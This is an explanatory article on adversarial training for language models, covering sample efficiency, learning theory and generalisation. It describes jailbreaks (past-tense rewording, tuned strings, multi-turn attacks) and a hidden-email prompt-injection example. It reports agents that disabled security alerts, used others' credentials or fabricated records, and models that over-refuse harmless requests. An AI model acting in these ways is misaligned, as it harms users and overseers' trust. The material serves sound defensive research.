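# Sample efficiency and generalisation in adversarial training

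## What adversarial training is and how it uses a counterexample

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to behave correctly on inputs chosen because the model fails on them. It alternates between searching for inputs on which the current model fails and training the model to handle them correctly. Each of these inputs is a counterexample, a case in which the model does something its developers do not want. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, now use it to defend against people who try to extract harmful answers from a model or make it act against its own user.

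A model that refuses "How do I do X?", for some harmful X, will sometimes answer "How did people do X?". In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this change of tense on 100 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all of them when they were asked as direct questions. With up to twenty past-tense rewordings of each request, the attack success rate (the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour) was 74%. They then trained the model on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a one-line refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the refusals made up 5% of the data. After this training, the past-tense attack succeeded on 0% of the other 50 requests, so the refusals generalised to new topics. But the model also began to refuse 22% of a set of harmless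 questions on similar topics, up from 3%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not try a third wording on the retrained model, but a later experiment on a different model suggests what might have happened. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) applied an established form of adversarial training to Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The training reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests, tried repeatedly, from 33% to 0%. For strings of odd characters that an algorithm tunes to break a model, the rate fell from 39% to 4%. For prompts in ordinary language, which a second model had composed to fit the harmful answer, it fell only from 98% to 88%.

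Nobody can list every wording in advance, so a counterexample is useful mostly for what the model learns from it about other inputs. Why does the model often learn so little about them, and what would help it learn more?

### The loop and its objective

The method dates from the mid-2010s. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made it practical in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a search that takes very little compute. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it the mathematical form that researchers still use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

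A search that needs little compute calculates, for each pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the classifier's error. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. The update step trains the classifier on the altered image with the original's label. Since each update changes the classifier, the search has to run again on the new version. On images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked test images, and a network trained in this way misclassified 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain comes almost entirely from using the search to choose the alterations.

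Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta,x,y)\,\big], \qquad\text{with}\quad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is the correct output for it.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which inputs and correct outputs come, that is, everything the model might meet, weighted by how often it comes up.
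- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may choose from, for example all those that move no pixel by more than a fixed small amount.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$.
- $W$ is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on one example.
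- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from $\mathcal{D}$.

The inner maximum over $\delta$ is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a given input that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimum over $\theta$ is the defender's problem of finding model parameters that keep the loss low even under that worst change. In practice, a program alternates between the two. It changes the input in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling it back into the allowed range after each step, and then makes an ordinary training update on the changed input.

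If the value of this objective is close to zero, practically no allowed change fools the model on inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, provided that the inner search finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that it does for images. They restarted their search from 100,000 random points around the same image and ended at nearly the same loss each time, though this cannot rule out a rare, much worse point that such searches miss. The guarantee also covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only small shifts in brightness, an attacker may still fool the model by rotating the image.

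There is a further gap, and it matters more for what follows. Nobody can compute an average over everything the model might meet. A developer has $n$ training examples and minimises the average over those:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

This is the empirical robust risk, the average of the worst-case loss around each training example. The population robust risk is the same average taken over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is the quantity in the objective above. Training reduces the empirical robust risk, but the population robust risk measures the model's loss on new inputs under attack, and it can stay high even when the empirical risk is near zero.

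Hu and colleagues use this distinction to explain their 88%. The training they tested does the inner search well, so the model becomes safe on prompts close to each training prompt. But the training prompts are a small sample of the ways people can ask for something harmful, and a past-tense question or a translation may be far from all of them. They add that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

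One of their comparisons suggests that the two problems are separate. They trained a version of Llama-3 8B on a wide range of generated ordinary-language prompts but left out the inner search. Attacks with ordinary-language prompts then succeeded in 23% of cases, while an attack that keeps randomly altering a prompt until one version works succeeded in 88%. The standard method, which includes the inner search but uses narrower data, had reduced the random attack's success rate to 0% but left the model weak against ordinary-language prompts.

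The formula also needs some interpretation for text, because one can't add a small number to a word as one can to a pixel. Some methods search over actual wordings, which is slow. Others, including the one behind the 88%, apply $\delta$ to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words before processing them. This makes the search fast, but the altered input may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

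### Three kinds of counterexample

A classifier correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this standard image counterexample from Goodfellow and colleagues. The change is about the size of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. Image counterexamples like this are convenient for training because the picture still shows a panda, so the program can copy the old label.

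A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get output that the model's developers have forbidden. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes it as a harmful request wrapped in some framing, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The framing changes the surface of the request but not its intent, so a jailbreak is fairly similar to the panda example. The correct behaviour is again easy to obtain, because the model already refuses the bare request. The paper's training method uses that refusal as the target for the disguised version.

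In a prompt injection the attacker is a third party, and the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read in the course of its work. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to the meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward every message with the word "confidential" to an outside address. The weakness behind this, according to Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, is that current models do not reliably tell instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. (Usage varies: Shi and colleagues call this an "indirect" injection and count jailbreaks among the "direct" ones.)

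Training a model to recognise harmful content does not help much with the vendor's email. Forwarding a message is an ordinary thing to ask of an assistant, and it is wrong here because of who asked.

The assistant should disregard the planted instruction and still draft the replies, so training it to refuse would also be wrong. When a user asks for something forbidden, the whole request is illegitimate, and a model that declines has done all that its developers want (though it may also help with some safe part of the request). The user with the inbox has asked for something legitimate. If the assistant stops work on seeing the hidden text, the private messages stay private, but the replies remain unwritten, and anyone who can send an email can stop it from working. Training on this kind of counterexample therefore has to teach the model both to ignore the planted instruction and to finish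 the user's task, and a model can learn the first at the expense of the second. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) notes that, in general, a model which does less is naturally harder to attack, and does not count this as useful robustness.

### Two ways to update a language model

Once the search has found a counterexample, developers of language models have two usual ways to train on it.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete correct response. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The update adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the attacked input, every word of the correct response becomes more probable. For the past-tense jailbreaks, the correct response could be the same stock apology every time. For prompt injections, each task needs a different response. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the production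 of these responses for the Gemini models. They took attacks that had succeeded, ran the model again with an added warning about private information, and kept the cases in which the attack now failed. A second filter kept only responses that ignored the injected instruction and carried out the user's request. Because the model generated these responses itself, they stay close to its usual output, which lowers the risk that the training damages its other abilities.

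Reinforcement learning does not need a written answer. The model produces its own responses to the attacked input, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score, or reward, therefore has to express what the developers want. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewards that OpenAI uses. For a jailbreak, a scoring guide measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the defender gets a high reward by keeping this harm score low, either by refusing or by giving a safe partial answer. For a prompt injection, the defender has to ignore the malicious instruction and also solve its original task.

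The two methods can work together, and Shi and colleagues used both. Supervised fine-tuning is the more direct way to show a model a behaviour it rarely produces unprompted. Reinforcement learning needs only a supply of attacks and a reliable score, so it is easier to run on a very large number of counterexamples.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most results in this field are attack success rates, which depend partly on how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges whether an attack has worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion broke OpenAI's GPT-4o on 57% of requests with a single past-tense rewording per request, and on 88% with twenty. The 88% figure is from using GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate for the same attack was 65%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that even their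 robustness ranking depends on how one measures success.

Studies also use different denominators for attack success rates. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, which gives a higher figure than averaging over all attempts. Some figures describe a model alone, while others describe a product with filters around it. In Anthropic's browser tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. Because of these differences, most comparisons of rates between studies are unreliable, though before-and-after comparisons within one study can usually be taken at face value.

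### Use on production models

The leading laboratories now routinely use adversarial training to build the models they sell. Google used the procedure of Shi and colleagues on Gemini 2.5. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes an ongoing version of the loop, in which the company catalogues new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and uses the results to harden Gemini. Anthropic trains its Claude models by reinforcement learning on injections planted in simulated web pages. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model used only to find attacks.

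Models resist attacks far better than they did in 2024, and they resist prompt injections better than jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injection succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts on an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, on the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement partly to new training techniques.

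## What sample efficiency means and how much one counterexample can teach

The sample efficiency of adversarial training is the amount of robustness a model gains per counterexample it trains on. A simple way to calculate it is

$$\text{sample efficiency}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{m}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate on attacks kept out of training and $m$ is the number of counterexamples. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, the rate fell from 74% to 0% after training on 394 rewordings, or about 0.19 percentage points per rewording. But the rewordings covered only 50 requests, which makes it 1.5 points per request, and they all used the same trick. A figure for sample efficiency therefore means little unless one also knows what counts as one counterexample and which attacks are in the test.

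The ratio also shrinks once the success rate is near zero, because further counterexamples can barely lower it. It is usually fairer to fix a target, such as a 30% success rate, and count how many counterexamples each method needs to reach it.

Counterexamples are only one of the costs. Compute efficiency is the robustness gained per unit of computation. The attacker also has a cost, the number of inputs it must try on the model for each counterexample it finds. And people may have to confirm that the model failed or supply the correct response, so there is a number of human labels per counterexample. Here are two invented methods that both reduce the attack success rate from 60% to 30%:

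| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples trained on | 100 | 10,000 |
| Processor-hours of training | 500 | 50 |
| Attacker queries per counterexample | 2,000 | 10 |
| Attacker queries in total | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Human labels per counterexample | 3 | 0.05 |
| Human labels in total | 300 | 500 |

Method A trains for a long time on a few attacks that took a lot of searching to find, and three people check each one. Method B makes one quick pass over many easy attacks, and people check one in twenty. A is 100 times as sample-efficient as B but only a tenth as compute-efficient. B uses far fewer labels per counterexample, but it needs so many counterexamples that it uses more labels overall.

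A developer will care most about sample efficiency when counterexamples come from real incidents or expert testers. If a program can generate them at will, computation is more likely to be the constraint.

The trade-off also appears in theory. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives two algorithms that use an attack program to train a robust classifier. The simpler one repeatedly attacks the current model on each training example and updates the model after every successful attack, until no attack works. The more elaborate one needs far fewer training examples for many kinds of model, but the proven upper bound on its calls to the attack program grows exponentially with the complexity of the set of models it chooses from.

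### A learner that takes a majority vote

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a setting in which one can work out exactly how much an ideal learner could get out of one counterexample. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It then receives inputs one at a time, gives one of two possible answers to each, and is told whether the answer was correct. Its mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes it can make, whichever rule is right and even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Each mistake is a counterexample to the learner's current rule, so the mistake bound is also the number of counterexamples the learner needs, in the worst case, before it stops making mistakes.

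The halving algorithm keeps a list of the candidates that agree with every answer so far. For a new input, it gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates give. If that answer is wrong, it deletes the candidates that gave it, which are at least half of the list. A learner that starts with $N$ candidates therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

Suppose every request to a chatbot has a danger score from 1 to 1,023, and the chatbot should answer requests below some cutoff and refuse the rest. The cutoff could be anything from 1 (refuse everything) to 1,024 (answer everything), so there are 1,024 candidate rules. An opponent does best by asking about the middle score, 512. Half of the candidates require refusing this request and half require answering it, so the opponent can declare either response wrong and still leave 512 candidates. The next mistake leaves 256, and after ten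 mistakes only one candidate remains. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most ten mistakes, and Littlestone proves that no algorithm can guarantee fewer for rules of this kind.

Some mistakes teach the learner more than others. At a score of 900, 900 candidates would refuse and 124 would answer. If the learner goes with the majority and the refusal turns out to be wrong, it can delete those 900 at once and will make at most six more mistakes.

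A learner that memorises corrections answers every request by default and keeps a list of the scores at which it should have refused. Being told to refuse at 600 doesn't change what it does at 601. If the true cutoff is 513, it therefore makes a separate mistake at each of the 511 scores from 513 to 1,023. If the cutoff is 1, it makes 1,023 mistakes.

Memorising would be the right approach if any pattern of answers and refusals could be correct. There would then be $2^{1023}$ candidates, and whatever corrections the learner had received, exactly half of the remaining candidates would refuse at any new score. The vote would always be a tie, and the halving algorithm would do no better than the memoriser. So the learner that makes only ten mistakes does better only because its starting list is limited to rules that refuse everything above some score.

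The limit of $\log_2 N$ isn't always tight. Littlestone gives a list of nine rules on which the halving algorithm can make three mistakes and a better algorithm never makes more than two. The smallest mistake bound any algorithm can achieve for a list is now called the list's Littlestone dimension. It is 10 for the 1,024 cutoffs.

Montasser and colleagues prove that this carries over to adversarial training. As long as some candidate rule is right on all the attacked inputs, the number of successful attacks on a learner that updates after each one can't exceed its mistake bound, whatever changes the attacker may make to the inputs. They also prove that ordinary data can't fully replace counterexamples. With the 1,024 cutoffs, an attacker can in some cases succeed about five times even against a learner that has unlimited ordinary data.

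### What the learner may guess and who picks the counterexample

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, analysed learning from equivalence queries, a setting that closely resembles adversarial training. The learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which can be any input on which the rule is wrong. Littlestone showed that this setting is nearly interchangeable with counting mistakes. A learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes can find the right rule with at most $M+1$ proposals, and a learner that needs $M$ proposals can be turned into one that makes at most $M$ mistakes.

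One of Angluin's examples shows how little a counterexample can teach. In a chatbot version, there are 1,024 possible requests, and the model should refuse only number 803. The learner may only propose rules that refuse a single request, and it proposes to refuse number 17. This rule is wrong about two requests, since it refuses 17 and answers 803. If the teacher returns 803 as the counterexample, the learner has the answer. But if the teacher returns 17, the learner can rule out only 17. An unhelpful teacher can keep doing this for 1,023 proposals.

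If the learner can also propose refusing nothing, the first counterexample to that rule has to be 803, the only request it gets wrong. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that refusing nothing is the majority vote in this example, because for any given request, 1,023 of the 1,024 candidates would answer.

One can put a number on the difference. If $V$ is the list of remaining candidates before a counterexample and $V'$ the list after it, the counterexample has supplied

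$$\log_2\frac{|V|}{|V'|}\ \text{bits}$$

of information about the right rule. Returning 17 supplies 0.0014 bits, and returning 803 supplies all 10. The majority vote guarantees at least one bit every time, because a counterexample eliminates the candidates that agree with the proposed rule on that input, and at least half of them do.

Most realistic sets of rules are much richer than this one, but they can have the same problem. Angluin's 1990 paper shows that for several standard classes, including the grammars that define programming languages, a teacher can answer every reasonably short proposal with a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny share of the candidates. So no algorithm that must express its proposals in the same form as the candidates can learn these classes from counterexamples alone in a reasonable time.

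This assumes the worst possible teacher. If the teacher instead picks at random between 17 and 803, the learner has an even chance of getting the answer each time, and needs about two counterexamples on average instead of up to 1,023. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) builds on a more general result of Angluin and Dohrn, who found an algorithm that needs about $\log_2 N$ random counterexamples on average for any list of $N$ rules. For 1,024 rules that is again ten, and the learner never has to propose a rule outside the list.

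*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any symmetric teacher, meaning one that would return the same counterexample if the proposed rule and the right rule swapped places. One example is a teacher that always returns the simplest input on which the two rules disagree. The proof uses the fact that two rules can't both be in the majority on an input where they disagree. So if a counterexample fails to halve the list, it would have halved the list with the two rules swapped. By choosing its proposals at random in the right proportions, the learner gets at least an even chance of halving the list each time. A refined version of the argument gives an expected number of proposals proportional to the Littlestone dimension.

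Testers who look for jailbreaks report harmful answers and ignore needless refusals, so they are not symmetric teachers. In the example with 1,024 requests, this would help the learner, because the only failure they could report is an answer to request 803. But they would never report a counterexample to a model that refuses everything, even though that model is wrong on the other 1,023 requests.

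How much a counterexample teaches also depends on how much the teacher reveals. When there are only two possible answers, hearing that one is wrong reveals the right one, but with $k$ possible answers it rules out only one. Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner that hears only "wrong" may need roughly $k\log k$ times as many counterexamples as a learner that is told the right answer, and that for some sets of rules no algorithm can do better. They give the example of users who flag a chatbot's response without correcting it. A chatbot has an enormous number of possible responses, so training on a correct response could teach it far more than a flag.

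### Which assumptions hold for a neural network

The guarantee of at most ten mistakes assumes that the right rule is on the list, that every correction is right, and that computation is unlimited. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model.

For images, there is good reason to think a right rule exists, since people still see a panda in the altered photograph, though a particular network may not be able to represent that rule. For language models, it is less clear what the rule would be. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made the problems less clearly defined as well as harder to solve. Two careful people can disagree about whether a partial answer to a chemistry question is harmful, and a developer's policy may not settle it.

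The same vagueness makes corrections unreliable. The two judge models that scored the past-tense attack on GPT-4o must have disagreed on at least 23% of the requests, and one of them was wrong each time.

Even one such error can make the halving algorithm fail. Suppose the true cutoff in the earlier example is 513, but an input at 300 is wrongly labelled "refuse". The learner deletes every cutoff above 300, including the right one. When an input at 400 is later correctly labelled "answer", no candidates are left. Other algorithms reduce a candidate's weight in the vote after an error instead of deleting it. Montasser and colleagues use a method of this type to guarantee a failure rate under attack of at most about twice that of the best available rule. If the best rule fails on 5% of attacked inputs, the guaranteed maximum is about 10%. This is much weaker than a guarantee that mistakes will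 eventually stop, but it doesn't require a perfect rule.

Angluin noted in 1988 that keeping an explicit list of candidates is infeasible for most purposes. Llama-3 8B has about 8 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each have $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. No computer could list them, and even if one could, the halving algorithm would guarantee only that it makes at most 128 billion mistakes. The best possible mistake bound may be far lower, since many settings produce the same behaviour, but nobody can calculate it from the model's size.

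Sometimes an algorithm that needs little compute gets close to the ideal without a list. Suppose that each request has some of 10,000 features, and the model should refuse whenever at least one of five particular features is present. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm starts by giving each feature a weight of 1, and refuses when the weights of the features present add up to more than 5,000. When it wrongly fails to refuse, it doubles the weights of the features present. After a needless refusal, it sets them to zero. Winnow makes at most 134 mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 50. The older perceptron also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but adjusts the weights by adding and subtracting. Littlestone cites experiments in which one perceptron algorithm's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, whereas Winnow's bound grows only with the logarithm.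 So the update method can make a large difference to sample efficiency even when the form of the rule and the compute per update stay much the same.

In other cases no fast algorithm can get close. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, construct a set of rules, each tied to a hard logic puzzle. An input names a puzzle and a position. If it names the rule's own puzzle, the right answer is the digit at that position in an encoded version of the solution. Otherwise the right answer is 0. A learner can answer 0 until it makes its first mistake, which reveals the puzzle. With unlimited time, it can then solve the puzzle and never make another mistake. A fast learner can instead memorise the digits, making one mistake for each. If such puzzles take exponential time to solve, as most computer scientists believe, no fast learner can do better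 than this by more than a constant factor. Blanc and colleagues designed these rules for the proof, and there is no particular reason to think that the rules for safe behaviour resemble them. But the result shows that a learner may have to give up compute efficiency to gain sample efficiency.

Random counterexamples don't guarantee fast learning if the list of candidates is infinite. Suppose that the one forbidden request can be any whole number, and that the teacher picks counterexamples at random but favours small numbers. If the forbidden number is very large, the teacher will almost always return the learner's own guess, and no fixed number of counterexamples is enough for every case. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that one can still bound the average number of counterexamples if the right rule also comes from a fixed probability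 distribution. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, whose earlier training already makes some rules much more likely than others. One would have to measure whether larger models learn more from each counterexample for this reason.

A neural network also can't generally propose the majority vote. Its updates change the parameters of a fixed architecture, and there may be no single parameter setting that matches the vote of many settings. Braverman and colleagues give an example with rankings. If the candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle and therefore not a ranking.

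A network in training has one setting of its parameters, not a list of the remaining candidates, and an update moves that setting towards the correct output on the counterexample. Many other settings would also give that output, including some that amount to memorising the counterexample. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had proved that ordinary adversarial training produces models that resist future attacks, even those from the same program that supplied the training attacks.

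## What it means for a fix to generalise

After training on the vendor's email, with its hidden instruction to forward confidential messages, an assistant will probably ignore that email. The developer also needs to know what else it will ignore. Here are five ways to test this, from the least to the most demanding:

| Test | What the developer keeps out of training | Example after training on the vendor's email |
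|---|---|---|
| The same attack on a new request | The requests or tasks in the test | White-on-white text that asks for a password instead of the messages |
| A variant of the same strategy | Some of the wordings or formats | The same demand in tiny grey print |
| An unseen strategy | Every example of one type of attack | Visible text that presents the forwarding as company policy |
| A new setting or kind of access | One way of reaching the model | An attacker who sees the assistant's replies and can write again |
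| The whole class of failures | Failures with the same cause but a different appearance | No attacker at all: the assistant deletes files because of an old note in a document |

A good score on new requests shows that the model did more than memorise the ones it trained on. The 0% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached on past-tense questions shows this, but it doesn't measure how the model handles other attacks.

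A good score on variants shows that the model doesn't depend on the exact form of the attack. But someone has to choose the variants, and some are much easier to resist than others, even when they look similar. On models without the extra training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the future tense broke GPT-4o on 61% of them, compared with 88% for the past tense. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 5% and 53%. A developer who had held out the future tense to test Claude would have seen a good score mainly because the test was easy.

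To test an unseen strategy, the developer has to keep every example of it out of training, including any that the developer's own tools generate. Hu and colleagues, for example, propose a method that combines the inner search with generated ordinary-language prompts. On Llama-3 8B, attacks with such prompts succeeded in 32% of cases against the new method and 88% against the standard one. But only the new method had trained on prompts of this kind, so its 32% measures resistance to new requests that use a familiar strategy, while the standard method's 88% measures resistance to an unseen strategy. On attacks that neither method had trained on, the two did about equally well. Tuned strings of odd characters succeeded in 8% of cases against the new method and 4% against the standard one, and an attack in which a model keeps rewriting the request succeeded in 8% and 13%. The new method therefore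 makes the model much more resistant to ordinary-language prompts, but these figures don't show that it generalises better to strategies outside its training.

Even a defence that blocks an unseen strategy may fail in a new setting. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences whose published attack success rates were below 10%. Those rates came from automated attacks that sent a single message. Human attackers who could hold a conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time. The comparison changes both the number of turns and the kind of attacker, so it can't show which mattered more. It does show that a low rate applies only to the access the attacker had in the test.

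Testing whether a fix covers the whole class of failures matters most to a developer, and it is the hardest test to run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Training the agent never to disable those alerts would remove the symptom, but the underlying failure was applying an instruction to something the user hadn't meant. The next case may involve neither Slack nor alerts. Nobody can hold out the whole class for testing, because that would require a list of every case in it.

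The nearest substitute is to watch for failures in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. A good score on these tests is stronger evidence about the failures already seen than about others in the same class.

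### Requests in the past tense or in another language

Some models resist attacks tuned by an algorithm but comply when a person rephrases the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two attacks on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Llama-3 70B as the judge. The first attack, which used strings of odd characters that others had tuned on a different model, succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with GPT-4o. The second, a newer and simpler attack that put each request as a question in the past tense, succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o.

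R2D2, an open model, is a more direct case because its developers had adversarially trained it against tuned strings. Direct requests succeeded in 23% of cases and past-tense questions in 98%, as judged by GPT-4.

What the model trained on determines which of the five tests a change to the past tense represents. For R2D2, which trained on strings of odd characters, it is an unseen strategy. For a model that learned to refuse from plainly worded harmful requests, it is closer to a variant, a new wording of something the model already refuses. The difficulty of a test depends on how far it lies from the training data in the model's own processing, which may have little to do with how similar two inputs look to people. To a person, a change of tense looks much smaller than a string of gibberish.

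Translation is a cleaner test than the past tense, because a faithful translation keeps the request the same, while a past-tense question may be a real question about history. By the GPT-4 judge's count, OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, failed on 84% and 78% of past-tense requests, but many of their answers were general information of limited use to an attacker. The summaries of the models' reasoning often described the request as possibly harmful, then gave its historical framing as a reason to answer. Training the models to recognise more dangerous requests would not have fixed those cases, because the fault was in the rule for handling a request already recognised as dangerous.

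The future tense was less effective on all eight of the other models, which fits the idea that they had learned to treat questions about the past as harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that the refusal training may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence on translation is mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which refusal training mostly carried over to other languages, while Hu and colleagues cite work in which translation into a language with little training data bypassed it. Both findings can be true, because a model has seen so much French alongside English that what it learns in one probably transfers to the other, but it may lack that connection for a language it has rarely seen.

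### Static and adaptive attacks

Any of these tests can use static attacks, which are fixed in advance, or adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or revises to beat the particular defence. A low success rate for static attacks is only weak evidence that adaptive attacks will also fail.

The fixed list usually consists of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers know the list, or attacks much like it, and keep adjusting the defence until the attack success rate is low. By then the list has become part of the training process, even if none of its attacks are in the training data.

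The other reason is arithmetic. A static test measures how often the model fails, and an adaptive attacker only needs to find one failure. Suppose that each attempt at a harmful request has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A static test with one attempt per request gives an attack success rate of about 1%. For an attacker who makes $k$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

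$$1-(1-0.01)^k,$$

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. This attacker learns nothing from its failures. One that does learn from them will usually need fewer attempts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

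An adaptive test can also be misread. A successful attack shows that the defence is breakable, but if the attack fails, a better or more patient attacker might still succeed. Measuring how much effort an attack takes can therefore be more informative. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a success rate with no limit on effort would not have shown the improvement.

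Static tests are still useful for noticing when a new model does worse on an old problem, and OpenAI tracks them across model versions for this purpose. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on those models, which describes such a regression. The company saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks decline and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

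OpenAI also combines fixed tests with adaptive audits. It gives auditor agents a large amount of computation to look for misbehaviour. The agents change the task or its environment, watch how the model responds, and revise their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a new fixed test for it.

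### Over-refusal

A model can pass every test so far by overgeneralising from a correction. If it refuses anything that resembles an attack, the attack success rate falls, but the model also becomes less useful.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures this with two rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives an unsafe answer. The harmless requests have to be difficult, such as those in the benchmark OR-Bench that look unsafe but aren't. Llama-3 8B refused one that asked for help with a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

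Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment shows how the breadth of the lesson depends on what accompanies the counterexamples. They kept the number of past-tense refusals the same each time and changed only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them:

| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
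| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Raising the share of counterexamples above 5% added almost no robustness and only made the model refuse more harmless requests. The same counterexamples can therefore produce a fairly precise fix or a very crude one, depending on how much of the training mixture they make up. The 2% mixture may be the best, depending on how bad a successful attack is compared with a needless refusal.

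Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% to 40.70%. The model with the highest rate, Airavata 7B, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5 7B had low rates of both over-refusal (0.80%) and unsafe answers (0.16%). Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.03).

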